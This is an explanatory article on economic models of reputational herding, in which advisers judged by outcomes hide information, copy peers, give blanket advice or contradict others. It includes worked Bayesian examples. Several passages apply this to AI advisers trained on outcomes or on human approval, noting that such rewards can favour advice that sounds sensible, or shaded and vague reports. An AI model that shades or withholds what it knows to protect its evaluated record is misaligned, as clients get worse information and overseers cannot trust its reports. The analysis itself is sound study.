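# Reputational herding and cautious advice when advisers are judged by outcomes

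## What does it mean to judge an adviser by outcomes?

Reputational herding occurs when an adviser sets aside what he knows and repeats the common view because it is safer for his reputation. It is studied in a branch of economics concerned with advisers who are judged by results. A fund manager, a surgeon, an engineer who certifies a new design and a political forecaster all have information that their clients lack and can rarely inspect. Clients can see the advice and, later, the outcome, and the adviser knows that they will use both to judge him.

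Economic models show that judging advisers by outcomes can make their advice worse. An adviser who wants to look competent may withhold information, copy other advisers, or steer clients towards options whose failure nobody will notice. Under other assumptions, the same desire makes advisers too bold. The problem now extends to AI systems, because developers can train them on how real events turned out.

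### The basic set-up

The adviser is the person or AI system that has private information and makes a report or recommendation. The evaluator is whoever judges the adviser's ability, such as a client, employer, market or developer. The adviser's reputation is the probability the evaluator currently assigns to the adviser having high ability.

*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) sets out the order of events that most of this work follows. The adviser receives a private signal about an unknown state of the world, such as whether a share will prove profitable. The signal's reliability depends on his ability, which in the basic version neither he nor the evaluator knows. He then sends a message. The evaluator observes the true state, compares it with the message, and revises the adviser's reputation. The adviser's payoff depends only on this revised reputation and rises with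 it.

The evaluator revises the adviser's reputation using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The evaluator multiplies the old reputation by the probability that a high-ability adviser would have produced this record, then divides by the probability that an adviser of unknown ability would have produced it.

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's simplest example, an adviser's ability is a number *t* between 0 and 1, and his signal matches the truth with probability (1 + *t*)/2. Suppose high ability means *t* = 0.6, so the signal is right 80% of the time, and low ability means *t* = 0, so it is right 50% of the time. The two states are equally likely, the adviser reports his signal honestly, and the evaluator initially thinks the adviser is equally likely to have high or low ability. The evaluator then expects a correct report with probability 0.5 × 0.8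 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65%.

- After a correct report, reputation rises to (0.5 × 0.8)/0.65 = 61.5%.
- After a wrong report, reputation falls to (0.5 × 0.2)/0.35 = 28.6%.

The fall is nearly twice as large as the rise because errors are rarer than successes here, and so more informative. But the two cancel exactly when weighted by how often they occur: 0.65 × 61.5% + 0.35 × 28.6% = 50%. Any evaluator who applies Bayes' rule and understands how the advice comes about expects, on average, to end up with the opinion he already has. Being judged by outcomes is therefore neither a penalty nor a reward in itself. A distortion needs some further source, usually a gap between what the adviser knows when he speaks and what the evaluator can reconstruct afterwards.

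The evaluator never sees the signal, so he has to guess how the adviser turns signals into messages. If he believes that the adviser says "yes" whatever the signal, he learns nothing from a correct "yes", and the adviser's reputation stays at 50%. Economists look for an equilibrium, in which the evaluator's guess is right and the adviser, given that guess, has no reason to behave differently.

### Forecasts and recommendations

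Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that the evaluator learns the true state whatever the adviser says. An election forecaster is in this situation, because the election takes place and someone wins, whichever candidate he named.

Recommendations often work differently. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, model an adviser who recommends either a safe option or a risky one. His principal, the person or body he advises, always follows safe advice but is more likely to follow risky advice when the adviser's reputation is higher, as when a committee gives a senior colleague more latitude. A success or failure is seen only if the risky option goes ahead. If the adviser recommends the safe option, or the principal rejects the risky one, nobody learns anything and the adviser's reputation does not change.

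This is chosen-action feedback, meaning that only the outcome of the action taken is observed. In this literature, safe advice is advice whose outcome reveals little about the adviser's ability, while risky advice leads to a visible success or failure. The terms describe the risk to the adviser's reputation rather than to the client, so a treatment that is bad for the patient can still be safe for the doctor.

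In this example, the adviser either endorses a project or advises against it. The numbers are the same as in the example above, so his reputation starts at 50%.

| Advice | Quality of the project | Reputation if the truth always comes out | Reputation under chosen-action feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | Good | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| Go ahead | Bad | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Do not | Good | 28.6% | 50% |
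| Do not | Bad | 61.5% | 50% |

A forecaster is penalized for errors in either direction. Under chosen-action feedback, an adviser who talks a client out of a good project is not penalized. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) describes the asymmetry: "A failed recommendation is visible; an unproposed project is not." An adviser who rightly talks a client out of a bad project gets no credit either.

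The 50% in the last column holds only if able and weak advisers recommend caution equally often, so that the advice alone is no evidence about ability. Lukyanov and colleagues build their signals to guarantee this. If able advisers found good projects more often than weak ones did, a long record of "do not" would itself count against an adviser, and caution would protect an adviser's reputation less.

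The missing feedback does not favor caution in this small example either, since risky advice also yields 50% on average. Caution gains an advantage when advisers can be more or less confident. The evaluator sees only that the adviser endorsed the project, and assumes he had the average confidence of advisers who do so. An adviser who is barely persuaded knows that his own chance of success is lower than that average implies. The career wedge is the reputation he expects to lose by endorsing the project anyway.

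Which of the two situations an adviser is in depends on whether the outcome can be observed even if the client doesn't act, not on the adviser's profession. A stock analyst who tells clients not to buy is making a recommendation, but he is in a forecaster's position because the share keeps trading and anyone can check him later. A surgeon who advises against an operation will never see how that patient would have fared with it. Some forecasts also come closer to chosen-action feedback because people act on them: if engineers reinforce a dam because an adviser predicted its collapse, they prevent the event that would have proved him right.

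### Career concerns and cheap talk

Holmstrom's *Managerial Incentive Problems* gave an explanation, which later work adopted, of why an adviser would care about his reputation. In Holmstrom's model, a manager has no bonus contract. Employers set his wage each period by what they expect him to produce, which depends on how able they think he is, and they learn about his ability only from his performance. Good results today therefore raise his future pay. Economists use the term "career concerns" for this interest in how present conduct affects one's reputation and, through it, one's future income.

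A manager can respond by working harder, hoping that employers will take the extra output for talent. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected mathematical errors in this part of the theory and found that the results remain qualitatively the same. A manager can also influence what employers learn through the decisions he makes. Ottaviani and Sørensen credit Holmstrom with the first model in which abler managers have more precise information about an investment, so the investment is also a test of the person who proposes it. For advisers, decisions matter more than effort in shaping what employers learn. Besides wages, the stake can be reappointment for company directors, re-election for politicians, or, for some people, simply being thought clever.

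The other borrowed idea is cheap talk, meaning messages that carry no direct penalty or reward for the sender, whether true or false. In the classic model (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the adviser wants a different decision from the one that would suit his client, much as a salesman does, so the client discounts what he hears. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) observed in a companion article that professional advisers often care about seeming well informed rather than about the decisions clients make on their advice. In the resulting model, reputational cheap talk, the adviser's only aim is to appear well informed. He has no conflict with his client over the decision, and the evaluator can check his advice against the facts, but whether he is honest still depends on the details of the information.

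Some models of reputation-minded advisers do not treat advice as cheap talk. In *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, the organisation commits in advance to carry out any risky recommendation, so the adviser is in effect making the decision. He also holds a small financial stake in the project. Theorems about what advisers will truthfully say therefore do not necessarily apply to what they will choose, or vice versa.

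### Copying and caution without a reputation at stake

Advisers may agree with one another or avoid risk for reasons other than wanting to look competent. Two of these reasons produce behaviour that observers easily confuse with reputational herding.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains informational cascades with a queue of people who each decide whether to adopt or reject something. Each person has one private signal, all signals are equally reliable, and everyone sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Ann goes first and follows her signal. If she adopts and Bob's signal is also favourable, he adopts too. If his signal is unfavourable, the two signals cancel, and by convention he follows his own and rejects. If both adopt, Carol infers that both had favourable signals. An unfavourable signal of her own would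 cancel only one of theirs, so she adopts whatever her signal is. If signals are right 70% of the time, she still puts the chance that adopting is correct at 70% when her own signal is unfavourable.

Carol is in a cascade, meaning her best choice no longer depends on what she privately knows. Her choice therefore adds no information, so the next person is in the same position, and everyone after her adopts too. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that even when signals are barely better than noise, fewer than four people on average act on their own information before a cascade starts. When signals are 70% reliable, 15.5% of such queues settle on the wrong choice. A little public news can overturn the agreement.

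Carol copies the others in the queue because she thinks they are probably right, and she would do the same if no one ever learned what she chose. A reputational herder may copy people he thinks are probably wrong. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, the second of two managers copies the first even when his own signal points the other way, because disagreement would make both of them look less able. In *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, Hirshleifer and Teoh (2001) class cascades as learning from observation and reputational herding as a response to payoffs, while noting that the two classifications can overlap. Letting everyone in the queue see the earlier signals as well as the choices would remove the cascade problem, but asking reputational herders for their signals helps less, because they have a reason to misreport them.

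Risk aversion, a preference for a sure thing over a gamble with the same average, can also look like reputational caution. A risk-averse adviser would rather keep a certain reputation of 50% than gamble between 61.5% and 28.6%, and that preference alone would make him avoid risky advice in the table above. Lukyanov and colleagues rule out risk aversion by assumption. In their model, the career payoff is proportional to reputation, and the adviser's financial stake matches the organisation's balance of gains and losses. He would approve exactly the projects the organisation wants if he had no career concerns, but those concerns make him decline some of them. Anonymity would separate the two motives in practice, because an adviser who fears for his client's money stays cautious when nobody can trace the advice to him, while one who fears for his reputation has no reason to.

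### Scores and training rewards

When the adviser is an AI, a formula can do part of the evaluation. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which a language model contributes to a scored prediction about something not yet observed.

A common score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance and says so, he expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If he hedges by saying 50%, or exaggerates by saying 90%, he expects 0.25.

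A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets his best expected score by reporting his true probabilities. Many natural-looking formulas lack this property. For example, if the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

Proper scoring rules and reputations are both ways of judging an adviser by outcomes. A proper scoring rule is a formula fixed in advance, under which the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. A reputation depends on what the evaluator believes about how the adviser behaves, and no one has designed it to reward honesty. A scoring rule also needs an outcome to score, so it can't score a forecast about a rejected option under chosen-action feedback, where only the chosen option's outcome is observed.

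In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program gives each answer a number called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. If developers compute the reward from how real events turned out, for example from the Brier score once a question has resolved, the model is outcome-trained.

Training on human approval uses the same method with a different reward. People rate or compare the model's answers, and developers commonly fit a second model to predict those ratings and use its predictions as the reward. These judgments come before any outcome, or without one, so the model can earn a high reward for advice that sounds sensible and then fails. A single model may go through both kinds of training.

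A language model earns no salary, and a Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts, not the forecaster's talent. But developers compare versions of a model and keep those with the better record, and this selection resembles a labour market more closely than a scoring formula does. The two questions are therefore when judging an adviser by outcomes distorts the advice, and whether an AI adviser trained on outcomes faces the same incentive.

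## Why would an adviser report what the evaluator already expects?

Suppose an adviser must predict whether a bill will pass parliament. He has no stake in the bill and only wants to look competent. Everyone will see the vote, so the evaluator can check his prediction whichever answer he gives. Even so, the adviser may hide what he knows. The simplest version of reputational cheap talk, a game with two possible outcomes, shows why. Economists have also run this game in the laboratory.

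An able adviser's information is always right, while an unable adviser's is right half the time. Neither the adviser nor the evaluator knows whether he is able, and both put the chance at 40%. His information is therefore right with probability 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%.

Both also start out thinking the bill has an 80% chance of passing. The adviser then privately hears that it will fail. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it passes drops to (0.8 × 0.3)/(0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%, so it is still more likely to pass than fail.

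If the evaluator takes the report at face value, a correct report raises the adviser's reputation from 40% to 0.4/0.7 = 57%. A wrong report cuts it to zero, because able advisers are never wrong. The adviser can now compare his two options:

- If he says "pass", he expects a reputation of 0.63 × 57% = 36%.
- If he says "fail", which is what he heard, he expects 0.37 × 57% = 21%.

So he says "pass".

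An adviser who hears "fail" should also put his own chance of being able at 21%. Bills like this one fail only 20% of the time, so an able adviser hears "fail" 20% of the time, while an unable one hears it 50% of the time. Hearing "fail" is therefore evidence that he is unable. He would reveal that evidence to the evaluator by honestly reporting "fail", and he can conceal it by reporting "pass".

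### When honesty pays

The adviser's reputation depends only on whether his report proves correct, so he names the result he thinks more likely. Let *a* be the accuracy of his information and *q* the prior chance that the bill passes, with *q* at least one half. If his information points to failure, the odds of failure against passage are (1 − *q*)*a* to *q*(1 − *a*). He reports honestly if the first number is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to *a* ≥ *q*, meaning that his information is at least as accurate as the prior is strong.

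Ottaviani and Sørensen write the same condition in terms of the adviser's average ability, which is 0.4 here. The prior must lie between (1 − 0.4)/2 and (1 + 0.4)/2, which is 30% to 70%. The table shows what happens under different priors when an adviser has heard "fail".

| Prior chance that the bill passes | Chance after hearing "fail" | Expected reputation if he says "fail" | Expected reputation if he says "pass" |
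|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 40% | 17% |
| 60% | 39% | 35% | 22% |
| 70% | 50% | 29% | 29% |
| 80% | 63% | 21% | 36% |
| 90% | 79% | 12% | 45% |

When the prior is above 70%, the adviser would say "pass" whatever he had heard. An evaluator who understands this stops taking him at face value, so the adviser's reputation stays at 40% and no equilibrium conveys any information. When the prior is between 30% and 70%, honest advice is possible but not guaranteed. If the evaluator expects empty talk, he ignores the adviser, who then has no reason to say anything meaningful. There is also a partly honest equilibrium in which, at a prior of 60%, an adviser who has heard "fail" admits it two times out of three and says "pass" the rest of the time.

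The adviser doesn't gain on average from reporting what the evaluator expects, since his expected reputation always equals the one he starts with. He is tempted to conceal what he knows only after he has heard something surprising, and by then he can't commit to being honest. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that losing this information benefits nobody on average. The client typically decides with worse information, and future employers learn less about whom to hire.

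### What the evaluator loses

"Pass" was the best single guess, since the bill still had a 63% chance. This does no harm to a client who wanted only a best guess, but it leaves him believing that passage is 80% likely when the adviser's information would have lowered his estimate to 63%. If he should prepare for failure whenever passage is less than 70% likely, he now won't.

The loss grows when several advisers do the same. Suppose two advisers of this kind, with independent information, have each heard that the bill will fail. Given both pieces of information, the chance of passage is 42%, so the best guess is now "fail", but each adviser says "pass" to protect his own reputation.

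Paying the adviser for a probability forecast under a proper scoring rule would have conveyed the missing information. An adviser who has heard "fail" believes 63%, and one who has heard "pass" believes 90%, so the evaluator could tell from the forecast which he heard. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, an adviser who believes 63% expects a score of 0.23 if he reports 63%, 0.26 if he repeats the prior of 80%, and 0.31 if he claims 90%.

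Asking for a percentage isn't enough to make the adviser report honestly. Ottaviani and Sørensen let him send any message, including "63%". If his payoff is his reputation, saying "63%" reveals that he heard "fail" and hurts him as much as saying so directly. A scoring rule avoids this because it bases his reward on the number itself. Some developers train AI with a reward for single right answers, which doesn't distinguish between 63% and 90%.

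*The Confidence Game* (2026), which studies how AI agents report confidence when people delegate to them, cites work in which proper scoring rules fail to produce honest reports because the outcome depends on the decision or the forecaster has a stake in the outcome. The forecast of the bill avoids both problems as long as the adviser has no stake in the vote and cannot affect it.

### Why richer information makes honesty harder

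The two-signal example favors honest reporting because the adviser can lie only by reporting the opposite of his signal, which makes him much more likely to be wrong when the prior is balanced. But most professional information comes in degrees, so an adviser can shade it slightly.

An adviser might be forecasting inflation when everyone expects 2% and his own data point to 4%. If the two are equally reliable, his best estimate is 3%. Able advisers have data close to the truth, so if the evaluator believes that he reports his raw data, he does best to claim that his data showed 3%. The evaluator then averages that with the expected 2% and arrives at 2.5%, half a point below the adviser's best estimate. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that the report always moves towards the expected value in a broad class of such problems, where the prior is symmetric around a single peak and abler advisers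 have signals closer to the truth.

Their more general theorem covers any signal that varies continuously and carries some information about ability. For reporting to be honest, an adviser must do best by claiming the signal they actually received, whatever that signal is. This condition almost never holds, and where it does, an arbitrarily small change in the prior or in the adviser's payoff can make it fail.

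They found two special cases in which advisers report honestly. In one, the adviser's signal is either exactly right or pure noise, as with a witness who either read a number plate or is guessing. The witness reports the number he has in mind because any other has almost no chance of being right. In the other case, nobody has any prior expectation, so the adviser has nothing to shade his report towards.

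Clients of reputation-minded advisers need not end up with beliefs that lean towards the consensus. The inflation forecaster shades his report because the evaluator believes him. A rational evaluator expects the shading and corrects for it, which gives the forecaster a reason to shade again, and precise reports lose their meaning. In equilibrium, advisers give vaguer advice, which is right on average but contains less than they know. If evaluators fail to correct for the shading, the bias can persist.

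This makes the loss hard to detect from a track record. If an equilibrium forecast is read as the best estimate that the message supports, it is unbiased and uses all the public information. To show that the adviser left something out, a researcher would need the adviser's private information, which researchers rarely have.

### Direction without strength

In *Professional advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) model an adviser who receives a signal between −1 and 1. The signal's sign gives the direction and its distance from zero gives the strength. Abler advisers have signals more closely tied to the truth. In this model, the adviser can convey at most two distinct messages, in effect "yes" and "no", however many words he has available. The article opens with a remark from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* that economists are "better at predicting the direction than the actual magnitude of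 events".

The bill example, now with a prior of 50%, shows why "strongly yes" drops out. The adviser is equally likely to have an ability of 1 or 0. Suppose the evaluator expects "mildly yes" from advisers with signals between 0 and 0.5, and "strongly yes" from those with signals above 0.5. An adviser with a signal of exactly 0.5 thinks the bill has a 62.5% chance.

- If he says "strongly yes", his reputation goes to 64% if the bill passes and 20% if it fails. He expects 47%.
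- If he says "mildly yes", it goes to 56% or 43%. He expects 51%.

This adviser prefers the milder message because the evaluator assumes that anyone who says "strongly yes" has the average signal of that group, and his own signal is weaker. Advisers with somewhat stronger signals make the same choice, until only those with signals above about 0.96 still say "strongly yes". Once the evaluator realises who is left, a failed "strongly yes" cuts reputation to about 2%, so even an adviser with the strongest possible signal prefers the milder message.

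When the prior is balanced, advice can be informative, because an adviser with favourable information expects "yes" to be right more often than "no". But with two possible outcomes and an average ability of 0.5, informative advice exists only if the prior lies between 49.3% and 50.7%. If the prior is below one third or above two thirds, no adviser in this model can say anything credible, however good his reputation. In the version with just two signals, an adviser with an average ability of 0.5 could be honest at any prior between 25% and 75%.

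A better reputation widens the range of priors over which an adviser is credible, at least with two outcomes, but it doesn't always make his advice more useful. With a prior of 50.5%, Ottaviani and Sørensen compare an adviser whose average ability is 0.50 with one at 0.49. A "yes" from the better adviser raises the client's estimate to 67.06%, while a "yes" from the weaker one raises it to 67.07%. The difference is tiny, but a client whose decision depends on a threshold between those two figures should consult the weaker adviser.

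### Which assumptions carry the results

The limit of two messages depends on how the signals are distributed. If unable advisers receive extreme signals more often than moderate ones, a moderate report makes an adviser look better, and Ottaviani and Sørensen construct an example with three messages: "yes", "no" and a middle one for signals weaker than about 0.8. Silence under a lopsided prior requires a ceiling on how informative a signal can be. Normally distributed signals have no such ceiling, so an adviser can always at least report whether his information lies above or below what people expected. The narrow band around 50% is therefore best read as a result of one convenient formula, not as an estimate of when real advisers are credible. The finding that advisers are not completely honest depends much less on these assumptions.

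The adviser's uncertainty about his own ability also matters. In the first example, an adviser who knew he was able would know the bill was going to fail, whatever the prior. When advisers know their own ability, some informative advice is always possible in this model, but they also have a reason to exaggerate.

Any honest advice depends on the evaluator seeing the outcome. In *Professional Advice*, an earlier working paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2002) consider an evaluator who never learns what happened and judges the adviser on his words alone. If the prior leans either way, the adviser conveys no information, because every adviser would choose whichever message makes him seem most able. Ignoring outcomes therefore can't fix the unwanted effects of judging advisers by them.

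Ottaviani and Sørensen add a penalty for inaccurate advice to the adviser's payoff, to represent concern for the client, and find that he still isn't completely honest if he gives any weight to reputation. They conjecture that the more he cares about accuracy, the finer the distinctions he can convey. Explicit payments could work better if the organisation can verify what the adviser said, because it can then attach a payment to each message that exactly cancels his gain from shading his advice. This may cost less if the payment also depends on the outcome.

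Finally, the evaluator in these models only forms an opinion. Adding rivals does not change what advisers report if they speak at the same time, have independent information and care about one another's reputations only in a simple, proportional way. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that this result does not cover contests in which the adviser with the best reputation takes everything. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), the evaluator chooses between advisers, and that choice can undo the pull towards the prior. In the paper's application to two chatbots, the comparison can lead the one that has the facts to report them truthfully.

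### Why advisers prefer blanket advice

Advisers can also be vague about when their advice applies. A consultant can tell a firm to enter a foreign market, or to enter only if a certain competitor stays out. The conditional version is more useful if he has picked the right condition, but it also tests whether he knows what matters.

Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, models this choice. The adviser recommends an action that may turn out good or bad, and he can attach a condition. Only a competent adviser's condition predicts whether the action will be good. Attaching one makes the advice more accurate on average, but it also lets the client learn about the adviser's competence. He leaves it out if his payoff is sufficiently concave in his reputation, meaning that the value of extra reputation to him falls fast enough as his reputation rises.

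Suppose the adviser is competent with probability 50% and the action is good 60% of the time. The client later finds out whether the action was good, even if he did not take it. "Do it" is right 60% of the time whether or not the adviser is competent, so the adviser's reputation stays at 50%. A conditional recommendation is always right if the adviser is competent and right half the time if he is not, or 75% of the time overall. His reputation rises to 67% if the recommendation proves right and falls to zero if it proves wrong.

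His average reputation is 50% either way. If his payoff is proportional to his reputation, he loses nothing by adding the condition, and even a slight concern for accuracy makes him add it. If his payoff is instead the square root of his reputation, which is concave, blanket advice gives him √0.5 = 0.71 and conditional advice gives him 0.75 × √0.67 = 0.61. He will then add the condition only if he cares enough about the extra 15 percentage points of accuracy to make up the difference.

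The forecaster in the bill example hid bad news he had already received about himself, even though his payoff was proportional to his reputation. Davies's adviser need not have had any bad news. He avoids the condition because it would test him, which makes sense for someone who could lose a secure position by making a visible mistake. An unknown adviser who gets hired only if his reputation rises above 60% would want the test, since blanket advice leaves him at 50% for certain.

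## Why do advisers copy one another, and when do they stand out on purpose?

An adviser often speaks after a colleague has taken a position on the same question. The evaluator can then compare the two advisers with each other as well as with the outcome, which gives the later speaker a new reason to hide what he knows. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their reputation in the labour market may rationally mimic other managers' investments and ignore substantial private information, even though this is socially inefficient. Under slightly different assumptions, advisers instead contradict one another too much.

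### Sharing the blame

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, two managers, A and B, decide in turn whether to invest. Each has a private signal, good or bad, and B sees A's decision before making his own. Neither manager knows whether he is able. Both care only about their reputations, so each decision works like advice to invest or not. An evaluator later learns whether the project was good, whatever the managers decided.

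The key assumption is that able managers all receive the same signal, even when it is misleading. An unable manager receives only noise, unrelated to anyone else's signal.

Suppose each manager has a 50% chance of being able, and the project has a 50% chance of being good. An able manager's signal is right 80% of the time and an unable manager's 50% of the time. Manager A gets a good signal and invests. The table shows manager B's reputation afterwards if the evaluator believes that B follows his own signal. The third column uses formulas from Moreno de Barreda's (2011) slides on the model, *Reputational Herding*. The last column drops the assumption that able managers share a signal.

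| B's decision | Project | B's reputation if able managers share a signal | B's reputation if all signals are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invests, like A | Good | 65% | 62% |
| Invests, like A | Bad | 46% | 29% |
| Declines | Bad | 53% | 62% |
| Declines | Good | 13% | 29% |

If B's signal is bad, it cancels A's good one, and he thinks the project is equally likely to be good or bad. If able managers share a signal, he expects a reputation of 56% from copying A and 33% from following his own signal, so he copies A and invests. He would also invest if his signal were good, so his decision doesn't depend on his own signal.

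When both managers invest in a bad project, B's reputation falls by only four points, from 50% to 46%. Able managers can be misled together, so a mistake they share is weak evidence against either of them. This is the effect that economists call sharing the blame. If B declines and the project succeeds, his reputation falls to 13%. There are three ways this can happen:

- Only A is able, with probability 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 10%.
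- Only B is able, with probability 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2.5%.
- Neither is able, with probability 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%.

B is wrong while A is right in 18.75% of all cases, and B is able in only 13% of those (2.5% of all cases). A and B cannot both be able in these cases, because two able managers never disagree. For the same reason, B gets less credit for being right alone (a 53% chance of being able) than for being right with A (65%).

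Once the evaluator understands that B always copies, B's reputation stays at 50% whatever happens to the project. B keeps copying because if he declined, and the evaluator inferred that he had a bad signal, his expected reputation would fall to 33%.

When B copies A, the investors lose a second opinion. Based on A's decision alone, the chance that the project is good is 65%. B's signal would have raised it to 74% or lowered it to 50%. If investing is worthwhile only above 60%, B wastes their money whenever his signal is bad, which happens 37.5% of the time after A gets a good signal.

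### Does copying require a shared truth?

Scharfstein and Stein thought so. In the last column of the table, where signals are independent, B expects 45% whether he copies A or follows his bad signal, so he might as well be honest.

In a 2000 comment, also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this tie is a coincidence. Scharfstein and Stein had assumed that a manager can learn nothing about his own ability from his signal alone. In this example, that is true only if the project has exactly a 50% chance of being good. If the chance is 55%, A's good signal and B's bad one still cancel, so B puts the chance at 55%. With independent signals, he now expects 47% from copying and 43% from honesty, so he copies.

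This is the same pull towards the expected answer as in the forecast of the bill, except that A's decision has changed what the evaluator expects. In the example, A is willing to be honest at any prior between 35% and 65%. Within that range, B copies A's decision to invest whenever the prior is above 50%. Ottaviani and Sørensen add that in a long enough line of such managers, copying is certain to begin.

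Copying can lose money even without a shared truth. If a good project earns $1 million and a bad one loses $1.5 million, B still invests in a project with a 55% chance of being good, even though it loses $125,000 on average.

The result at a 50% prior also depends on there being only two possible signals. Ottaviani and Sørensen add a third, meaning "no news", which able and unable managers receive equally often. If it arrives 20% of the time in this example, B copies A even when the prior is 50% and signals are independent.

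A concern for reputation sometimes leads people to reveal more information than a concern for profit would. Suppose the prior is 50%, signals are independent, and a good project earns $1.5 million while a bad one loses $1 million. Someone investing his own money would still follow A despite a bad signal, because at even odds he expects to gain $250,000. Everyone after him would do the same, starting a cascade. A manager who cares only about his reputation is willing to act on his bad signal, so those after him learn what it was.

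Copying is still more likely when able managers receive the same signal, and some forms of copying occur only then. Ottaviani and Sørensen give an example in which a few signals are conclusive. If signals are independent, a manager who has proof that a project is bad always says so, and the group eventually learns the truth. If able managers receive the same signal, he may hide the proof. Suppose able managers find conclusive evidence 40% of the time and unable ones 30% of the time, and manager A has invested because of a weaker, misleading signal. If manager B reveals that the project is bad, he will turn out to be right, but the evaluator's estimate of the chance that he is able will fall to 42% because he disagreed with A. If he invests and turns out to be wrong along with A, the estimate will be 53%. B is more likely to hide the proof when A has a good reputation, or when able and unable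 managers differ little in how often they find conclusive evidence.

All these models assume that advisers get information without effort. In *The Consequences of Endogenizing Information for Herd Behavior*, managers must exert effort to become informed about a project, and herding disappears. The decision then rests with the first manager, the second, or both. Herding in Scharfstein and Stein's sense means ignoring information one already has, so their result applies better to advisers who learn things in the course of their work than to those who must decide whether to investigate.

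### Following a market price

An investor who copies earlier buyers in a financial market pays a higher price, because their purchases have already pushed it up. In standard models of trading, this price adjustment prevents cascades, because a trader with an unfavourable signal can still profit by selling at a price that does not yet reflect it.

In *Asset Price Dynamics When Traders Care About Reputation*, Dasgupta and Prat (2004) add fund managers who care about both profit and reputation. The asset will be worth either $1 or nothing, and the managers do not know their own ability. Suppose, as before, that half of them are able and get signals that are right 80% of the time, while the rest get signals that are right 50% of the time.

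When the price is 90 cents, a manager with a bad signal thinks the asset is worth 83 cents, so he expects to earn 7 cents by selling, leaving aside the dealer's margin. But the asset will probably pay out, so he expects a reputation of 34% if he sells and 56% if he buys. At 99 cents, he expects to earn less than a cent by selling, and he expects a reputation of 29% if he sells and 61% if he buys. As the price rises, selling earns him less and hurts his reputation more, so above some price he ignores his signal.

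Trades then carry no new information and the price stops moving, possibly at the wrong level. In Dasgupta and Prat's model, the price never reaches the asset's true value, even after infinitely many trades. The model does not assume that able managers receive correlated information, which supports Ottaviani and Sørensen's view that this assumption is not essential.

### Contradicting others to prove ability

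In the models above, advisers don't know how good they are. An adviser who does know may want to contradict the common view, because weaker advisers find that harder to do.

Ottaviani and Sørensen work out what happens when advisers know their own ability exactly. Suppose 90% of projects are good, half of advisers are able, and their signals have the same accuracy as before. If advisers did not know their ability, they would all say "invest" and the evaluator would learn nothing. When they do know it, able advisers follow their signals, while unable advisers usually say "invest" but, in equilibrium, bluff by warning against about 24% of projects.

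| Advice | Project | Reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | Good | 51% |
| Invest | Bad | 21% |
| Don't invest | Bad | 77% |
| Don't invest | Good | 45% |

An able adviser with a bad signal still thinks the project has a 69% chance of being good. He advises against it anyway, because he expects others to put the chance that he is able at 55% if he warns against the project and 42% if he endorses it. An unable adviser learns nothing from his signal and expects 48% either way. In equilibrium, some unable advisers must also warn against the project. If none did, a warning would prove ability however the project turned out, and every unable adviser would want to give one.

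A false warning does little damage to an adviser's reputation here. Able advisers warn against 20% of good projects and unable ones against 24%, so the evaluator learns little about an adviser's ability from this mistake.

Together, these advisers warn against 25% of projects, although only 10% are bad. This is called anti-herding, because they depart from the common view more often than their information justifies. A client who took every warning literally would reject many good projects. A client who understood the advisers' motives would lower his estimate of the chance that a project is good only from 90% to 79% after a warning, and raise it to 94% after an endorsement. He would be better informed than if none of the advisers had known their own ability.

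Advisers who give a number may also exaggerate it if they know how able they are. Suppose everyone expects inflation of 2%, and an able and an unable adviser both have data that point to 4%. The able adviser trusts his data more, so he might estimate 3.6% while the other estimates 2.4%. Estimates far from 2% therefore tend to come from able advisers. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if the evaluator takes each report as an honest best estimate, advisers report a number further from 2% than their real estimate. If he takes each report as raw data, they still shade the figure in their data towards 2%, though abler advisers do so less.

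Decision makers who take advice are also tempted to stand out. A minister who accepts his advisers' recommendation gives the public little evidence of his own judgement, because a minister who knew nothing could have done the same. Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, finds that decision makers with career concerns contradict the prior view and other people's recommendations too often. Some decline to consult advisers even when advice is free. Advisers who care only about the outcome may still misreport what they know, because they expect the decision maker to overreact against their advice.

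Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, predict that the same person will be too bold at first and too cautious later. Their manager invests repeatedly in one project and wants to look like a fast learner, so he begins by exaggerating his new information. Later, he becomes unwilling to respond to what he learns, because changing course would cast doubt on his earlier judgement. The evaluator sees the investments but not whether they were right, so the manager is judged more by how he decides than by outcomes.

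### Being the only one who is right

A good reputation is worth less if a rival has one too. Effinger and Polborn (2001), in *Herding and anti-herding*, assume that an expert is most valuable when he is the only able one. If the advantage of being the only able expert is large enough, the second expert always opposes the first, but if it is smaller, the second may copy the first.

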